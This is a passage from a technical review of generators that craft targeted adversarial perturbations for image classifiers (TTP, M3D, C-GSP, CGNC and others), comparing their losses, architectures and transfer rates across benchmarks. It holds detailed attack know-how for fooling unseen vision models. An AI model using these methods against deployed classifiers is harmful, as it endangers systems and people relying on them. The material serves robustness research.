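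CD-AP (cross-domain adversarial perturbations), which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the training loop but uses a relativistic cross-entropy loss. This loss compares the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed and clean images, so it depends on how much the generator has changed the output. The aim was to make the perturbation depend less on the kind of picture it is added to, so that an attacker could train the generator on paintings or comics, for example, and use it on photographs.

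To train a generator with either loss, the attacker needs a surrogate whose labels include the target class and a set of images, which can be unlabeled. None of the images has to show the target class.

Naseer and colleagues (2021) see this dependence on labels as the weakness of both methods. The surrogate's decision boundary for "fire truck" depends partly on accidents of its training. A generator trained only to push images across that boundary may learn little about what fire trucks have in common, and another network's boundary may lie elsewhere.

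### Matching real pictures of the target: TTP

Naseer and colleagues' method, TTP (transferable targeted perturbations), uses images of the target class instead of its label. The attacker runs these images through the surrogate and trains the generator until perturbed images produce similar outputs.

Let $p'_i$ be the surrogate's softmax output for the $i$-th perturbed image in a batch, and $q_i$ its output for the $i$-th real picture of the target. The difference between two such outputs can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

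$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The divergence changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, so TTP adds the two versions together:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[D(p'_i\,\|\,q_i) + D(q_i\,\|\,p'_i)\big].$$

An example with three classes, fire truck, tow truck and goldfish, shows how TTP's matching loss differs from cross-entropy. A real photograph of a fire truck might get probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, because a fire truck looks a little like a tow truck. Suppose a perturbed image gets 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. Cross-entropy for the target is 0.105 in both cases, so GAP's loss doesn't distinguish between the two outputs. TTP's matching loss is 0.17 for the perturbed image and would be zero for a perfect match. Minimizing it therefore pushes the generator to reproduce the target's resemblances to other classes, which other networks may well share.

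The pairing within a batch is random, so the generator can't match each partner exactly and can only learn outputs typical of the class.

TTP's loss has two further terms. For the first, $L_{\text{aug}}$, the attacker rotates, crops, flips or recolours a copy of each training photograph, passes the copy through the generator too, and applies the same matching loss. This term favours patterns that still work after such changes, much as diverse inputs do in an iterative attack.

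The neighbourhood term concerns how the images in a batch relate to one another. For the real pictures, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every pair. For the perturbed images, they compare each one with the perturbed altered copies. A softmax turns every row of both tables into probabilities, $\bar S^t$ for the target pictures and $\bar S^s$ for the perturbed ones, and the loss compares the tables:

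$$L_{\text{sim}} = \sum_{i,j}\left[\bar S^t_{ij}\log\frac{\bar S^t_{ij}}{\bar S^s_{ij}} + \bar S^s_{ij}\log\frac{\bar S^s_{ij}}{\bar S^t_{ij}}\right].$$

If the surrogate treats photographs of fire trucks as very similar to one another, it should treat the perturbed images as about equally similar. The full loss is the unweighted sum $L_{\text{match}} + L_{\text{aug}} + L_{\text{sim}}$.

Naseer and colleagues trained each generator for 20 epochs on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 1,300 pictures of the target class. To find out which parts of their method, TTP, mattered, they used perturbations learned on ResNet-50 to attack a VGG-16 trained on stylised ImageNet, whose pictures have repainted textures. With the basic matching loss alone, TTP's success rate was more than twice that of the older generators GAP and CD-AP. Adding altered copies raised it by another large amount, and the neighbourhood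 term raised it somewhat more.

TTP compares outputs without using labels, so its surrogate can be trained without them. Naseer and colleagues also trained TTP on features from MoCo, a network that learned from unlabelled images, and it still beat GAP and CD-AP, which used surrogates trained with labels.

### Surrogates that disagree: M3D

M3D (minimising maximum model discrepancy) addresses the gap in the averaging argument. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of its theory, success on an unseen victim model depends on the error on the surrogates and on the largest disagreement between possible surrogates.

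The logic behind such a bound is short. If the victim $F$ fails to output the target for a perturbed image $x'$, then either the surrogate $f$ also fails or the two networks disagree. For a family $\mathcal{H}$ of networks that contains both,

$$\Pr[F(x')\neq t] \;\le\; \Pr[f(x')\neq t] \;+\; \max_{f_1,f_2\in\mathcal{H}}\Pr[f_1(x')\neq f_2(x')].$$

Suppose the surrogate fails to predict the target class on 5% of perturbed images, and any two networks in the family disagree on at most 20% of them. The victim then fails to predict the target class on at most 25%, so the attack succeeds at least 75% of the time.

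Training an ordinary generator lowers only the first term on the right, while M3D is designed to lower the second as well. It trains two surrogates so that their outputs differ as much as possible on the perturbed images while both still classify ordinary photographs correctly. The generator then learns perturbations that make both surrogates output the target, which reduces how much their outputs can differ. Training alternates between the surrogates and the generator, so the surrogates don't stay frozen here.

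The bound gives a reason for the design but no guarantee in practice. Two trained networks can only approximate the largest disagreement in a family, and a victim with a very different architecture may lie outside it. The results are encouraging all the same. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, M3D averaged 76.0% over VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, compared with 52.3% for TTP. (Both averages are calculated from the individual rates.)

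### Pattern injection, and the need for target pictures

DGTA-PI (dynamic generative targeted attack with pattern injection), from 2023, changes both the generator's architecture and its training. Some of its filters are dynamic (computed from the input image), while others are the same for every image. The aim is to combine the fine adjustment of an iterative attack with the general patterns of a generator. Pattern injection adds an encoded pattern of the target class to the generator's features, so the decoder can use that pattern as well as the image.

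Fang and colleagues point out that TTP and DGTA-PI need samples of the target class to compute their losses. These are easy to get for an ImageNet class, since the training set has about 1,300 pictures of each, but could be hard to get for a rare object. GAP and CD-AP don't need these samples, but they can only target classes among the surrogate's labels. In principle, TTP could target a class outside those labels if the attacker had enough pictures of it.

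TTP still requires labelling in practice because someone has to choose pictures of the target class, even though Naseer and colleagues describe these pictures as coming "without their original labels".

Fang and colleagues also argue that these methods can't work across domains when the training images lack the target class. This is too strong for TTP, which keeps the images it perturbs separate from the target pictures and needs only the target pictures to show the class. Naseer and colleagues trained a version that perturbed paintings but used the same kind of target pictures. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 77.5% over four victims, compared with 79.7% for the version trained on photographs.

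### How the four generators compare

Fang and colleagues list results for GAP, CD-AP, TTP and DGTA-PI under the eight-class protocol, with a perturbation budget of 16. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the averages over the six black-box victim models. All figures are percentages.

| Generator | Inception-v3 itself | Six victims, from Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 itself | Six victims, from ResNet-152 |
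|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 86.9 | 36.2 | 84.9 | 35.1 |
| CD-AP | 94.2 | 45.1 | 96.6 | 40.7 |
| TTP | 91.4 | 31.1 | 95.1 | 60.1 |
| DGTA-PI | 94.6 | 52.8 | 96.5 | 65.4 |

DGTA-PI ranks first with both surrogates. TTP ranks last with Inception-v3 but second with ResNet-152, where its average is nearly twice as high. The averages of GAP and CD-AP are slightly lower with ResNet-152 than with Inception-v3.

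Some individual results also depart from the pattern in the averages. With Inception-v3 as the source model, CD-AP beats DGTA-PI on Inception-ResNet-v2, 60.1% to 55.0%, and with ResNet-152 as the source, it beats TTP on the same victim. CD-AP does relatively well when the victim belongs to the Inception family. TTP's results range from 16.4% (Inception-v3 to ResNet-152) to 83.0% (ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121).

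Matching real pictures was supposed to make TTP's generator less dependent on the surrogate's peculiarities. But TTP's results vary more with the surrogate than those of the other three, and they are poor with Inception-v3. This may be because the generator is trained to reproduce the surrogate's whole output, including the small probabilities of a thousand classes. If those small probabilities are peculiar to Inception-v3, the generator learns them too. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

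Naseer and colleagues' main comparison couldn't have revealed the problem, because none of its surrogates was an Inception network. They used ten target classes and applied each generator to the 49,950 ImageNet validation images outside its target class. Each row below gives averages over four victims, with a budget of 16. Po+Trip is the strongest iterative attack in this comparison.

| Surrogate | Po+Trip | GAP | CD-AP | TTP |
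|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 37.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.9 | 40.2 | 46.8 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.2 | 64.2 | 69.4 | 79.7 |

Here TTP leads with every surrogate, and its lead is largest with VGG-19, the weakest surrogate. The ranking is the same in a test with 100 target classes, where TTP averages 74.3%, CD-AP 55.7% and GAP 52.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. TTP scores only about five points lower than on the ten classes, while the others each drop by more than ten, so the ten-class test evidently overstated the older generators' performance most.

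### Generators against iterative attacks

Generators look far better than iterative attacks in the last table, and Naseer and colleagues conclude that they are. Fang and colleagues' results appear to support this. In their test from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, the logit attack, which maximises the target's raw score, succeeds for only 12.7% of images, while every generator exceeds 50%. But other measurements of the logit attack are far higher. The table below gives targeted success rates on DenseNet-121, in per cent, all with a budget of 16.

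| Test | Surrogate | Targets | Logit attack | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Eight classes | 12.7 | 83.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, main test | ResNet-50 | One label per image | 72.5 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, comparison with TTP | ResNet-50 | Ten classes | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| Naseer and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Ten classes | – | 81.6 |

The rates for TTP agree to within four points across three research groups, but the logit attack's rate differs by a factor of six. Fang and colleagues' version of DenseNet-121 can't simply be harder to attack, because that would lower TTP's rate too. The budget can't be the cause either, since it is the same everywhere.

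Using fixed target classes doesn't seem to be the cause either. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with ten fixed classes and with a separate label for each image. Fang and colleagues' eight classes could be harder than average, but the difference in difficulty would have to be enormous to explain the results.

A more plausible explanation is that Fang and colleagues ran fewer steps, a number their main text doesn't give, but this can't account for the whole gap. After only 20 steps, Zhao and colleagues already had 29.3% on DenseNet-121, more than twice Fang and colleagues' figure. Stopping too early should also have lowered the result on Inception-v3, but Fang and colleagues report 10.1% there, close to the 9.4% that Zhao and colleagues report after 300 steps and well above the 3.0% they report after 20.

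The cause is unknown, but the remaining candidates are the surrogate and details of the set-up, such as image size, preprocessing and the exact pretrained weights. ResNet-152 may be a worse surrogate than ResNet-50 for iterative attacks, but it would be strange for that to lower the results on DenseNet-121 and not on Inception-v3. SU, the self-universality attack, also reaches only 16.1% on DenseNet-121 in the same test, so the low figure isn't an error in a single row.

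Zhao and colleagues' figures have some independent support. They report 42.6% for cross-entropy from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports 44.9% for the same pair. The latter figure rises to 66.3% when the attacker then fine-tunes each perturbation in the surrogate's feature space. The 12.7% is therefore a poor guide to what iterative attacks can do from a ResNet.

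Naseer and colleagues probably used a weak baseline too. In their tests, the Po+Trip attack reached 19.4% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, while Zhao and colleagues got 54.7% with the same attack after 300 steps.

Zhao and colleagues' direct comparison with TTP is the fairest available because both attacks used the same surrogates, images and ten target classes. The researchers varied the perturbation budget and tested both a single ResNet surrogate and four ResNets together.

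| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9 | 72.5 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5 | 46.8 | 92.6 | 87.0 |

With one surrogate and the usual perturbation budget, TTP beats the logit attack by four to six points. At half the budget, the logit attack is seven points ahead on DenseNet-121 and level on VGG-16. With four surrogates, the logit attack beats TTP in every comparison, by up to 29 points.

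Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tight budget hurts TTP more because it relies on drawing recognisable features of the target class, which requires larger perturbations. They also suggest that TTP gains less from extra surrogates because training on a large dataset already teaches it good features from a single surrogate. This second explanation fits the results at a budget of 16 better than those at 8, where TTP with four surrogates still performs much worse than the logit attack.

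These tests all used ResNets, which are good surrogates for iterative attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the generators' advantage is much larger. Zhao and colleagues' logit attack reaches 5.3% on DenseNet-121 and 3.7% on VGG-16, while Fang and colleagues report 33.5% to 47.4% for the generators on DenseNet-121 and 25.7% to 48.1% on VGG-16. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also reports that iterative targeted attacks generally transfer worse from Inception-v3 than from ResNet-50.

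Newer iterative attacks have narrowed this gap. Weng and colleagues' truncated feature mixing averaged 34.7% from Inception-v3, above TTP's 31.1% but well below DGTA-PI's 52.8%. This comparison is rough because the victims and targets differ. Still, the case for generators seems strongest when the attacker has only one surrogate and it is a poor one.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes both kinds of attack, though they warn that comparing across categories may mislead. Over the same three convolutional victim models, the logit attack averages 19.6%, clean feature mixup 54.7% and the everywhere attack 60.5%. M3D is higher at 76.0%, but L2T, an iterative attack that varies how it transforms the image and was originally designed for untargeted use, reaches 82.8%.

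The generators' figures in this benchmark call for some caution. TTP hits the target for only 71.1% of images on ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate, compared with 97.0% when Naseer and colleagues trained and tested on that network. The generators may have been trained on a ResNet-50 with different weights, which would have made their test harder than that of the iterative attacks.

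## Generators that take the target class as a label

An attacker using single-target generators has to train 1,000 networks to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A multi-target generator takes the target class as an input, so the attacker can train one network and choose a different target for each image.

### The multi-target objective

Let $c$ be the target class, drawn from a list of $K$ classes. The attacker solves

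$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\big[L\big(f(x+G_w(x,c)),\,c\big)\big], \qquad \|G_w(x,c)\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The training loop is the same as for a single target, except that the attacker draws a target class at random for each photograph, gives it to the generator along with the photograph, and computes the loss against that class. In a batch of 32 photographs with eight possible targets, each target comes up four times on average.

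If all the classes are equally likely, the objective equals

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(f(x+G_w(x,c)),\,c\big)\big],$$

which is the average of $K$ single-target objectives. With separate weights for each class, this would split into $K$ independent problems. With shared weights, an update that helps one class can help or harm the others.

### MAN: one network for 1,000 classes

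Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, introduced the multi-target adversarial network, or MAN, to cover every ImageNet class with one generator. The target enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else. (Fang and colleagues describe MAN as conditioned on a class index, but MAN converts the index to a one-hot vector before using it.)

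Han and colleagues tried two ways of combining this vector with the image. In both, an encoder first turns the photograph into $C$ channels, each a coarse grid of numbers. The first version, MANc, copies the one-hot vector to every position of the grid. This adds $K$ channels, with all ones in the target's channel and all zeros in the others. A convolution then reduces the $K + C$ channels back to $C$, and the decoder turns the result into the altered image.

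The other version, MANr, uses the label to turn the image channels up or down. A small two-layer network converts the one-hot vector $\mathbf{t}$ into $C$ factors between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbf{t}' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1\mathbf{t})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. MANr multiplies each channel by its factor, so a factor of 0.9 leaves a channel nearly unchanged and a factor of 0.1 almost switches it off.

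The loss is cross-entropy for the target class plus a penalty on the distance between the original and altered images. For testing, Han and colleagues rescaled every perturbation to a root-mean-square change of 10 on the 0–255 scale. This limits the overall change, but individual pixel values can still change by more than the usual limit of 16. They gave each of 5,000 validation images ten random target labels. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each network output the target, and asterisks mark white-box results.

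| Surrogate | Version | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | MANc | 99.2* | 66.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16 | MANr | 99.1* | 54.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 | MANc | 7.6 | 7.7 | 98.1* | 55.4 |
| ResNet-152 | MANr | 5.8 | 6.1 | 98.2* | 49.7 |

A single generator can evidently learn to make its surrogate predict any of the 1,000 classes. The attack also succeeds for more than half of the images on a network closely related to the surrogate, but for very few on a network from the other family.

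Fang and colleagues blame the large number of classes for MAN's poor transfer. That is probably only part of the reason, because Han and colleagues' single-target generators also transferred poorly between families. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, GAP reached 0.5% and a single-target version of MANc 0.9%, both below the multi-target result. In the other direction the single-target version of MANr did better than the multi-target one, with 20.5% on VGG-16. (These comparisons are rough, since the single-target tests used one fixed class and ten times as many images.)

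Han and colleagues trained single-target and multi-target versions of MANr for the same number of steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested both on the same target. With ResNet-32 as the surrogate, the multi-target version raised the success rate from 58.7% to 67.7% on VGG-16 and from 75.7% to 82.2% on VGG-19, although it was trained on that target only about a tenth as often. They conjecture that competition between target labels pushes the network towards features that generalise better.

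### C-GSP: from one-hot label to perturbation

C-GSP, which Yang and colleagues presented in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021), keeps MANc's basic design but limits how many classes each generator serves. It produces a perturbation as follows:

1. Write the target class as a one-hot vector.
2. Pass this vector through a small mapping network, which turns it into a learned vector for that class.
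3. Encode the photograph as a grid of features, copy the class vector to every position, and stack the two along the channels.
4. Decode the combined features into a raw output $o$ of the same size as the photograph.
5. Bound the output with the smooth projection $\epsilon\tanh(o)$ and add the result to the photograph.

The generator also blurs the bounded perturbation with a small Gaussian kernel $\mathcal{W}$, giving $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathcal{W} * \tanh(o)$. Blurring helps against networks trained to resist attacks, but it can weaken a perturbation if the generator was trained without blurring. Yang and colleagues found that blurring CD-AP's perturbations after training cut its average success rate over six ordinary victim networks from 45.1% to 22.6%, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. C-GSP blurs during training too, so the generator learns patterns that still work when blurred.

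Yang and colleagues tested C-GSP under the eight-class protocol with a budget of 16. The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from their results on the six black-box victim models.

| Attack | Networks trained for eight classes | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, 300 steps | None | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| CD-AP | 8 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| TTP | 8 | 46.0 | – |
| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1 | 47.0 |

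A single C-GSP network therefore beats eight CD-AP networks with either surrogate. C-GSP also changes the projection and the blurring, so its lead doesn't show that learning several targets together improves transfer. Yang and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to these two changes, which they tested in single-target attacks built on CD-AP.

C-GSP's advantage over TTP is less certain. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues report 60.1% for TTP and 47.0% for C-GSP. With Inception-v3, they report 31.1% for TTP, while Yang and colleagues report 46.0%, so TTP's apparent weakness with that surrogate may partly reflect how Fang and colleagues trained it. Their figures for C-GSP are also lower than the original ones on some victim models.

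The logit attack scored much lower in Fang and colleagues' paper than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Most of Fang and colleagues' figures for the attack are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, who ran it for 300 steps. If Fang and colleagues reused those results, the lower scores can't be explained by stopping the attack too soon.

Other experiments varied the training images and the generator. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP reached 79.9% on DenseNet-121 when trained on ImageNet, 70.3% when trained on MS-COCO (a smaller set of everyday photographs) and 60.4% when trained on comics. These rates are higher than in the main test and the paper doesn't give their target classes, so they are useful only for comparison with each other. Training on random noise gave poor results even on the surrogate, as did replacing the encoder-decoder with BigGAN, a network designed to create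 images from random vectors. The generator evidently needs to be trained on real pictures, but they can be very different from the photographs it will later alter.

Yang and colleagues also trained C-GSP for one target class, the sea lion, and compared it with a universal perturbation at a budget of 10. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the attacked model, C-GSP succeeded on 29.8% of images and the universal perturbation on 1.6%. In the reverse direction, both succeeded on less than 0.2%. MAN's results show the same asymmetry, so even a generator trained for one class can fail almost completely with a poor surrogate.

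### Dividing the classes into groups

Yang and colleagues cover all 1,000 classes by dividing them into 20 groups of 50 and training one C-GSP generator for each group. The attacker uses the generator whose group contains the target class.

The grouping aims to put dissimilar classes together. Yang and colleagues measure similarity with the classifier's own weight vectors, one per class, on the assumption that a classifier gives similar weights to classes that look alike. With $\theta_i$ for the weight vector of class $i$ and $s$ for a scale factor, the similarity of two classes is

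$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

This equals 1 if the two vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. A sampling method called a k-determinantal point process (k-DPP) then draws a group $S$ of $k$ classes with probability

$$P(S) \propto \det(A_S),$$

where $A_S$ is the table of similarities among the classes in $S$. The determinant is large when the classes differ and close to zero when any two are nearly the same. For a group of two classes with similarity $a$,

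$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & a\\ a & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-a^2 .$$

Two classes with a similarity of 0.9, perhaps two breeds of terrier, get a weight of 0.19. A terrier and a barbell with a similarity of 0.1 get 0.99, so the method is about five times as likely to draw that pair together. It draws each new group from the remaining classes. The last group is whatever is left, so its variety depends on the earlier draws.

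Grouping gives each generator far fewer classes to learn and reduces interference between them. Yang and colleagues compared a group of similar classes with a varied one and found that the similar group had a higher training loss and poorer transfer, which they attribute to "mutual influence among conditions". Similar classes can share patterns, but the generator must also learn the small differences between them, because a perturbation aimed at one terrier breed fails if the victim model predicts another.

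This seems to contradict Han and colleagues' conjecture that competition between labels is useful. Both could be true if competition helps when there are few, mostly distinct classes, as in CIFAR-10, and hurts when many similar classes share the same weights. Neither paper tests this directly.

In a test with 1,000 possible targets and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP's 20 generators averaged a 29.1% success rate across the six victim models, compared with 2.0% for the logit attack. C-GSP's rate is 22 points below its eight-class result, though part of the drop may come from harder targets, since the eight fixed classes may not be typical.

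### Why success falls as classes are added

Yang and colleagues found that C-GSP works well up to a moderate number of classes and then gets worse, which they attribute to the limited capacity of a single generator. The weights have to store a pattern for every class and how to fit that pattern to different photographs, so a generator of fixed size has less capacity for each class as more are added.

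Training time is also limited. Fang and colleagues train their generator for ten passes through about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The classes therefore share about 12.8 million training examples, each with one random target.

| Classes served by one generator | Training examples per class |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1,600,000 |
| 50 | 256,000 |
| 200 | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 12,800 |

Each single-target TTP generator trained on a million examples. An eight-class generator gets more examples per class than TTP, while a 1,000-class generator gets about one-eightieth as many as TTP. The 1,000-class generator would have to train for 1,250 epochs to match the eight-class figure.

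The shortage is smaller than these numbers suggest, because part of what the generator learns from one class, such as how to place a pattern on a cluttered background, also helps with the others. For example, MAN's training schedule comes to about 9,000 examples per class, yet it hit the target on its surrogate at least 98% of the time. Fitting the surrogate evidently takes little training per class, but learning patterns that also work on other networks may take much more.

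Longer training would make up for a shortage of examples, but if capacity is the limit, only a larger network or a shorter list of target classes would help. C-GSP splits the list into groups, which relieves both problems, so we can't tell from its success which matters more.

A large number of classes doesn't always ruin transfer, however. *CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) trained one generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 as joint surrogates. With targets drawn from all 1,000 classes, it averaged 93.4% on ResNet-34, VGG-13 and DenseNet-169. On five selected classes it averaged 94.6%, while separate GAP generators with the same network design and surrogates averaged 85.7%. This was an easy test, because every victim came from the same architecture family as a surrogate, and because Phan and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, limited the perturbation's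 overall size rather than its largest change. They also randomly dropped parts of the perturbation during training, which helps transfer and which GAP didn't do. Even so, the 1,000-class generator did no worse than the GAP generators on the classes that both could target.

### What a one-hot label lacks

A one-hot vector identifies the target class but contains no information about what that class looks like or which other classes it resembles. Any two different one-hot vectors have a cosine similarity of zero and a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, so the inputs for "sea lion" and "barbell" are as far apart as those for two breeds of terrier.

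Fang and colleagues argue that generators that take class labels can learn about the target only from the surrogate's classifications, and so learn the surrogate's particular class boundary. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, also object that one-hot labels are discrete and carry little prior knowledge of the target. Both groups propose conditioning the generator on an input that already contains such knowledge when training starts.

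But the generator doesn't have to keep the one-hot vector in its original form. Its first layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights $M$, and this simply selects one column:

$$M\,\mathbf{1}_c = M_{:,c}.$$

Each class has its own column of trainable weights, which later layers use to represent that class. The columns start out random. Whenever class $c$ is the target during training, the surrogate's gradient updates column $c$, and two classes that need similar perturbations can end up with similar columns.

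Phan and colleagues observed a similar pattern in CAG, which stores a learned array of numbers for each class. They reduced the arrays for the ten CIFAR-10 classes to points on a plane. The points were scattered at random before training, but after 500 epochs car lay close to truck, horse to deer, and dog to cat. The training used no text or list of similar classes. But CAG also uses these arrays to encode the photograph's true class, so the arrangement may not come only from learning to hit targets.

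Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that a generator with one-hot labels learns patterns that other networks recognise as the target class. They trained C-GSP on Inception-v3, rescaled 1,000 of its perturbations to the normal pixel range and fed them to other classifiers without the photographs. The average confidence in the target class was 0.46 on DenseNet-121, 0.44 on Inception-v4 and 0.35 on ResNet-152. For perturbations from an iterative attack with momentum, it was below 0.01.

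A designer could also give the generator information about which classes are similar without using text. C-GSP takes this information from the classifier's weights to form its groups, but doesn't pass it to the generator. ESMA, an attack that Gao and colleagues (2023) describe in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, comes closer. It uses the surrogate to learn a vector for each class, then trains a single generator for all the classes. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) reports that ESMA beat other attacks, including TTP, by an average of 4–8% on ten classes. The pre-trained vectors may not account for all of this improvement, since ESMA also steers images towards examples of the target class that are easy for the surrogate to classify.

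The criticism is therefore right about the input, but it goes too far if it means that the generator can never learn what the label leaves out. However, the generator learns about resemblance only through the surrogate, so it can also learn mistaken associations that other networks don't share. Learning resemblances also takes many examples. The CIFAR-10 arrays were trained on about 2.5 million examples per class, while a 1,000-class ImageNet generator trained for ten epochs gets 12,800. If a text embedding helps by supplying resemblances in advance, it should help most when one generator is trained on many classes with few examples of each.

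## Generators that take a CLIP text embedding

Fang and colleagues replaced the one-hot label with CLIP's embedding of the phrase "a photo of a {class}", which carries information about the target class before training starts. Their generator, CGNC (CLIP-guided generative network with cross-attention), is naturally compared with C-GSP, the earlier multi-target generator that takes one-hot labels, because both use the same cross-entropy loss and smooth projection, and much the same decoder.

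### From a phrase to a perturbation

If the target class is sea lion, CLIP's text encoder turns "a photo of a sea lion" into an embedding of 512 numbers. The attacker doesn't change the encoder during training, so a phrase always gives the same embedding. With eight target classes, the attacker could compute the embeddings once, store them and not run CLIP again.

The embedding reaches the generator by two routes. The first starts with a small network, the purifier, which reduces the 512 numbers to 16. Fang and colleagues build it from fully connected layers with spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector. In CGNC's public code the purifier is a single such layer, a matrix $M$. After the division, $M$ can bring the embeddings of two phrases closer together but can't move them further apart:

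$$\|Mu_a - Mu_b\| \le \|u_a - u_b\|.$$

The generator appends the 16 numbers to the image's channels at every position, as C-GSP does with its class vector, but at several scales instead of one. In the public code, it first combines the photograph's three colour channels with 16 constant channels, and a convolution turns these 19 channels into 64. The generator then appends the 16 numbers again, and another convolution halves the grid's width and height. It repeats these two steps once. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 256 numbers at each.

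The second route skips the purifier and sends the original 512 numbers to two cross-attention layers in the decoder, which use them to alter the grid. The decoder then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and bounds the result with $\epsilon\tanh(o)$.

The attacker trains CGNC like other multi-target generators, but also makes an altered copy of each photograph. The generator perturbs both images, and the loss includes the cross-entropy on both.

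### Cross-attention with a single key

Cross-attention lets one set of vectors collect information from another. In CGNC the first set is the decoder's grid $z$, with one vector per position, and the second is the text $u$. Three trainable matrices turn these into queries, keys and values:

$$Q = zW_q, \quad K = uW_k, \quad V = uW_v, \qquad \text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

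where $d$ is the length of a query. Each position compares its query with every key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If a position scores three keys at 2, 1 and 0, it receives a mixture of 67% of the first value, 24% of the second and 9% of the third. Image generators that work from text usually have a key for each word or part of a word, so one part of the picture can draw on "lion" and another on "beach".

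CGNC has one text vector per image and therefore one key. A softmax over a single score $s$ is always $e^s/e^s = 1$, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = uW_v .$$

All 3,136 positions receive the same vector, regardless of their queries. The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ have no effect on the output, and their gradients are zero.

The paper gives $z$ and $u$ one row per image in the batch. Taken literally, these dimensions mean that $QK^\top$ would compare every image with every phrase in the batch, so an image aimed at "sea lion" could pick up values from "barometer". The public code instead gives each image its own list of keys, with one entry.

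The layer is still useful because it adds a target-specific vector in the middle of the decoder, bypassing the 16-number bottleneck. Standard blocks of this type also let the grid positions attend to one another and apply a small network to each position after adding the text vector, so the text's effect can still depend on what the photograph shows at that position. But the positions can't select anything from the text unless the attacker gives the decoder CLIP's separate vectors for the parts of the phrase, before the encoder condenses them into one.

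### The reported gains and the two sets of baselines

Under the eight-class protocol with a perturbation budget of 16, CGNC's average targeted success rate over the six black-box victims is 52.80% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate model and 58.40% with ResNet-152. According to Fang and colleagues' figures, these rates are 10.08 and 17.88 percentage points higher than C-GSP's.

Chen and colleagues list the same rates for CGNC but higher ones for C-GSP, averaging 51.08% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 47.03% with ResNet-152. These figures reduce CGNC's lead to 1.72 and 11.37 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on label conditioning also uses the higher figures, which come from the original C-GSP paper, *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the surrogate in brackets.

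| Victim | C-GSP, original (Inception-v3) | C-GSP, Fang and colleagues (Inception-v3) | CGNC (Inception-v3) | C-GSP, original (ResNet-152) | C-GSP, Fang and colleagues (ResNet-152) | CGNC (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | – | – | – | 37.7 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 33.3 | 51.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 45.1 | 20.3 | 34.2 |
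| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 42.5 | – | – | – |
| DenseNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 85.7 |
| GoogleNet | 40.0 | 40.0 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 62.2 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 63.4 |

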